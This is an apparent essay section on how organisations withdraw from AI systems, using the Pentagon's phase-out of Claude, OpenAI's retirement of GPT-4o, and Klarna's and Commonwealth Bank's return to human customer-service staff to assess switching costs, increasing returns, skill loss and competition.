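According to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026), Anthropic won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified networks. Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes". In early March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had given the military six months to phase Claude out.

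A Pentagon memo dated 6 March already let units apply for exemptions to keep using Claude for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. CBS News reported that only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. A Reuters report in Air Force Times described other obstacles. The head of a security contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, and called the cost of replacement substantial but gave no total. Palantir's Maven, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps choose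 targets, used prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Developers could also lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data.

Some staff deliberately moved slowly. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

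In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, just after the six months had run out. He is quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael said that Maven had moved months earlier and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the designation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling made a quick return to Claude less likely.

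The 90% figure is rough, and it comes from the official in charge of the policy, who is not a neutral judge of its progress. If it is roughly right, the move went much faster than the warnings in March suggested. The department may have sped up certification, or the early estimates may have been too high. Smaller organisations began sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that ten defence start-ups backed by one investor were replacing Claude within days of the ban.

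Almost all of this was a change of supplier. The main evidence of a return to human work comes from the Reuters report, in which an official said that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Excel. They could evidently still do these tasks, though the official considered the shift wasteful. Meanwhile, the department was encouraging more use of AI. One official told Vincent that staff had to put each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

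Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the department now uses several. This should make it easier to change suppliers again, but not to return to human work.

### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

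On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company justified the removal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure may understate its popularity among users who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Even 0.1% amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

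TechRadar reported renewed anger, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users trying to recreate the model themselves. This time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal. Its announcement, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, confirms the removal from ChatGPT but adds that developers can still build on the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

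Since August, OpenAI had released newer models that it said addressed most of the complaints, and users had had six months to get used to them. Businesses often get a transition period like this as standard. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations temporary access to some older models if their workflows rely on them.

None of the four explanations for lasting dependence includes attachment to a particular model. A person could keep all their skills, have a replacement that does the same tasks at the same price, and still miss the old model. Attachment probably matters less for an agent that buys tents than for one that people talk to every day. But the same product can do both, and a person who likes a chatbot's company may also let it shop for them.

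### Bringing human staff back

Customer service provides a clearer example of a firm moving back towards human work. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

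Klarna returned only partly to human staff, as its AI assistant went on handling about two-thirds of enquiries. The company was adding people for the cases it did not want to automate. It never tried to run customer service without AI, so its experience is little evidence of how hard that would be.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision sooner. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, accepted that it still needed the jobs and let the staff stay.

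The bank reversed its decision within about a month, before it had lost the staff, while Klarna had to recruit more than a year after its announcement. The model of switching costs predicts this difference, because going back becomes more expensive as staff leave. Reversal is also easier in customer service, where many people can learn the work quickly. A firm that had let its pricing specialists go might find few people to hire.

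### The four mechanisms in practice

The evidence is clearest for switching costs. The Defense Department had to recertify systems and rebuild workflows, and some GPT-4o users needed time to move their work. In both cases, this work delayed the change but didn't prevent it. Many Pentagon staff and GPT-4o users resisted because they liked what they had, so resistance was not always a sign of lock-in.

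There is less sign of increasing returns. Maven's prompts and workflows had developed around Claude, which resembles Arthur's simpler history, in which other things adapt to a technology. But most of that investment belonged to the organisations that were switching. Claude's value to them did not depend much on how many other people used it, and no one described losing access to customers or trading partners by leaving. A shop that stopped accepting orders from agents might lose that access.

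Skill loss is harder to assess because none of these organisations measured what its staff could do before and after. The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel had kept at least some of their ability, and the Australian bank never lost its experienced workers.

Competition favoured continued use of AI in one case and human staff in the other. Rivalry between AI companies gave the Defense Department several replacements to choose from, and Michael argued for using more than one model because the leading supplier keeps changing. An organisation that thinks this way will readily switch suppliers but is unlikely to give up AI. Klarna's customers noticed worse service, which made human staff worth paying for. In a market where customers also use agents, fewer people would be there to notice such a decline.

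These cases are a biased sample of withdrawals. The press covers a dispute with the Pentagon or thousands of angry subscribers, but not a camping shop that cancels its pricing agent and goes back to a spreadsheet. The programmers who so easily replaced Claude Fable 5 would have gone unnoticed if a researcher had not counted their code changes. News reports therefore make leaving look harder than it usually is. They also miss firms that want to leave but think they can't, because those firms never announce an attempt. Suppliers' records of cancelled contracts could reveal more of the easy withdrawals, if suppliers noted whether each customer moved to another agent or hired a person.
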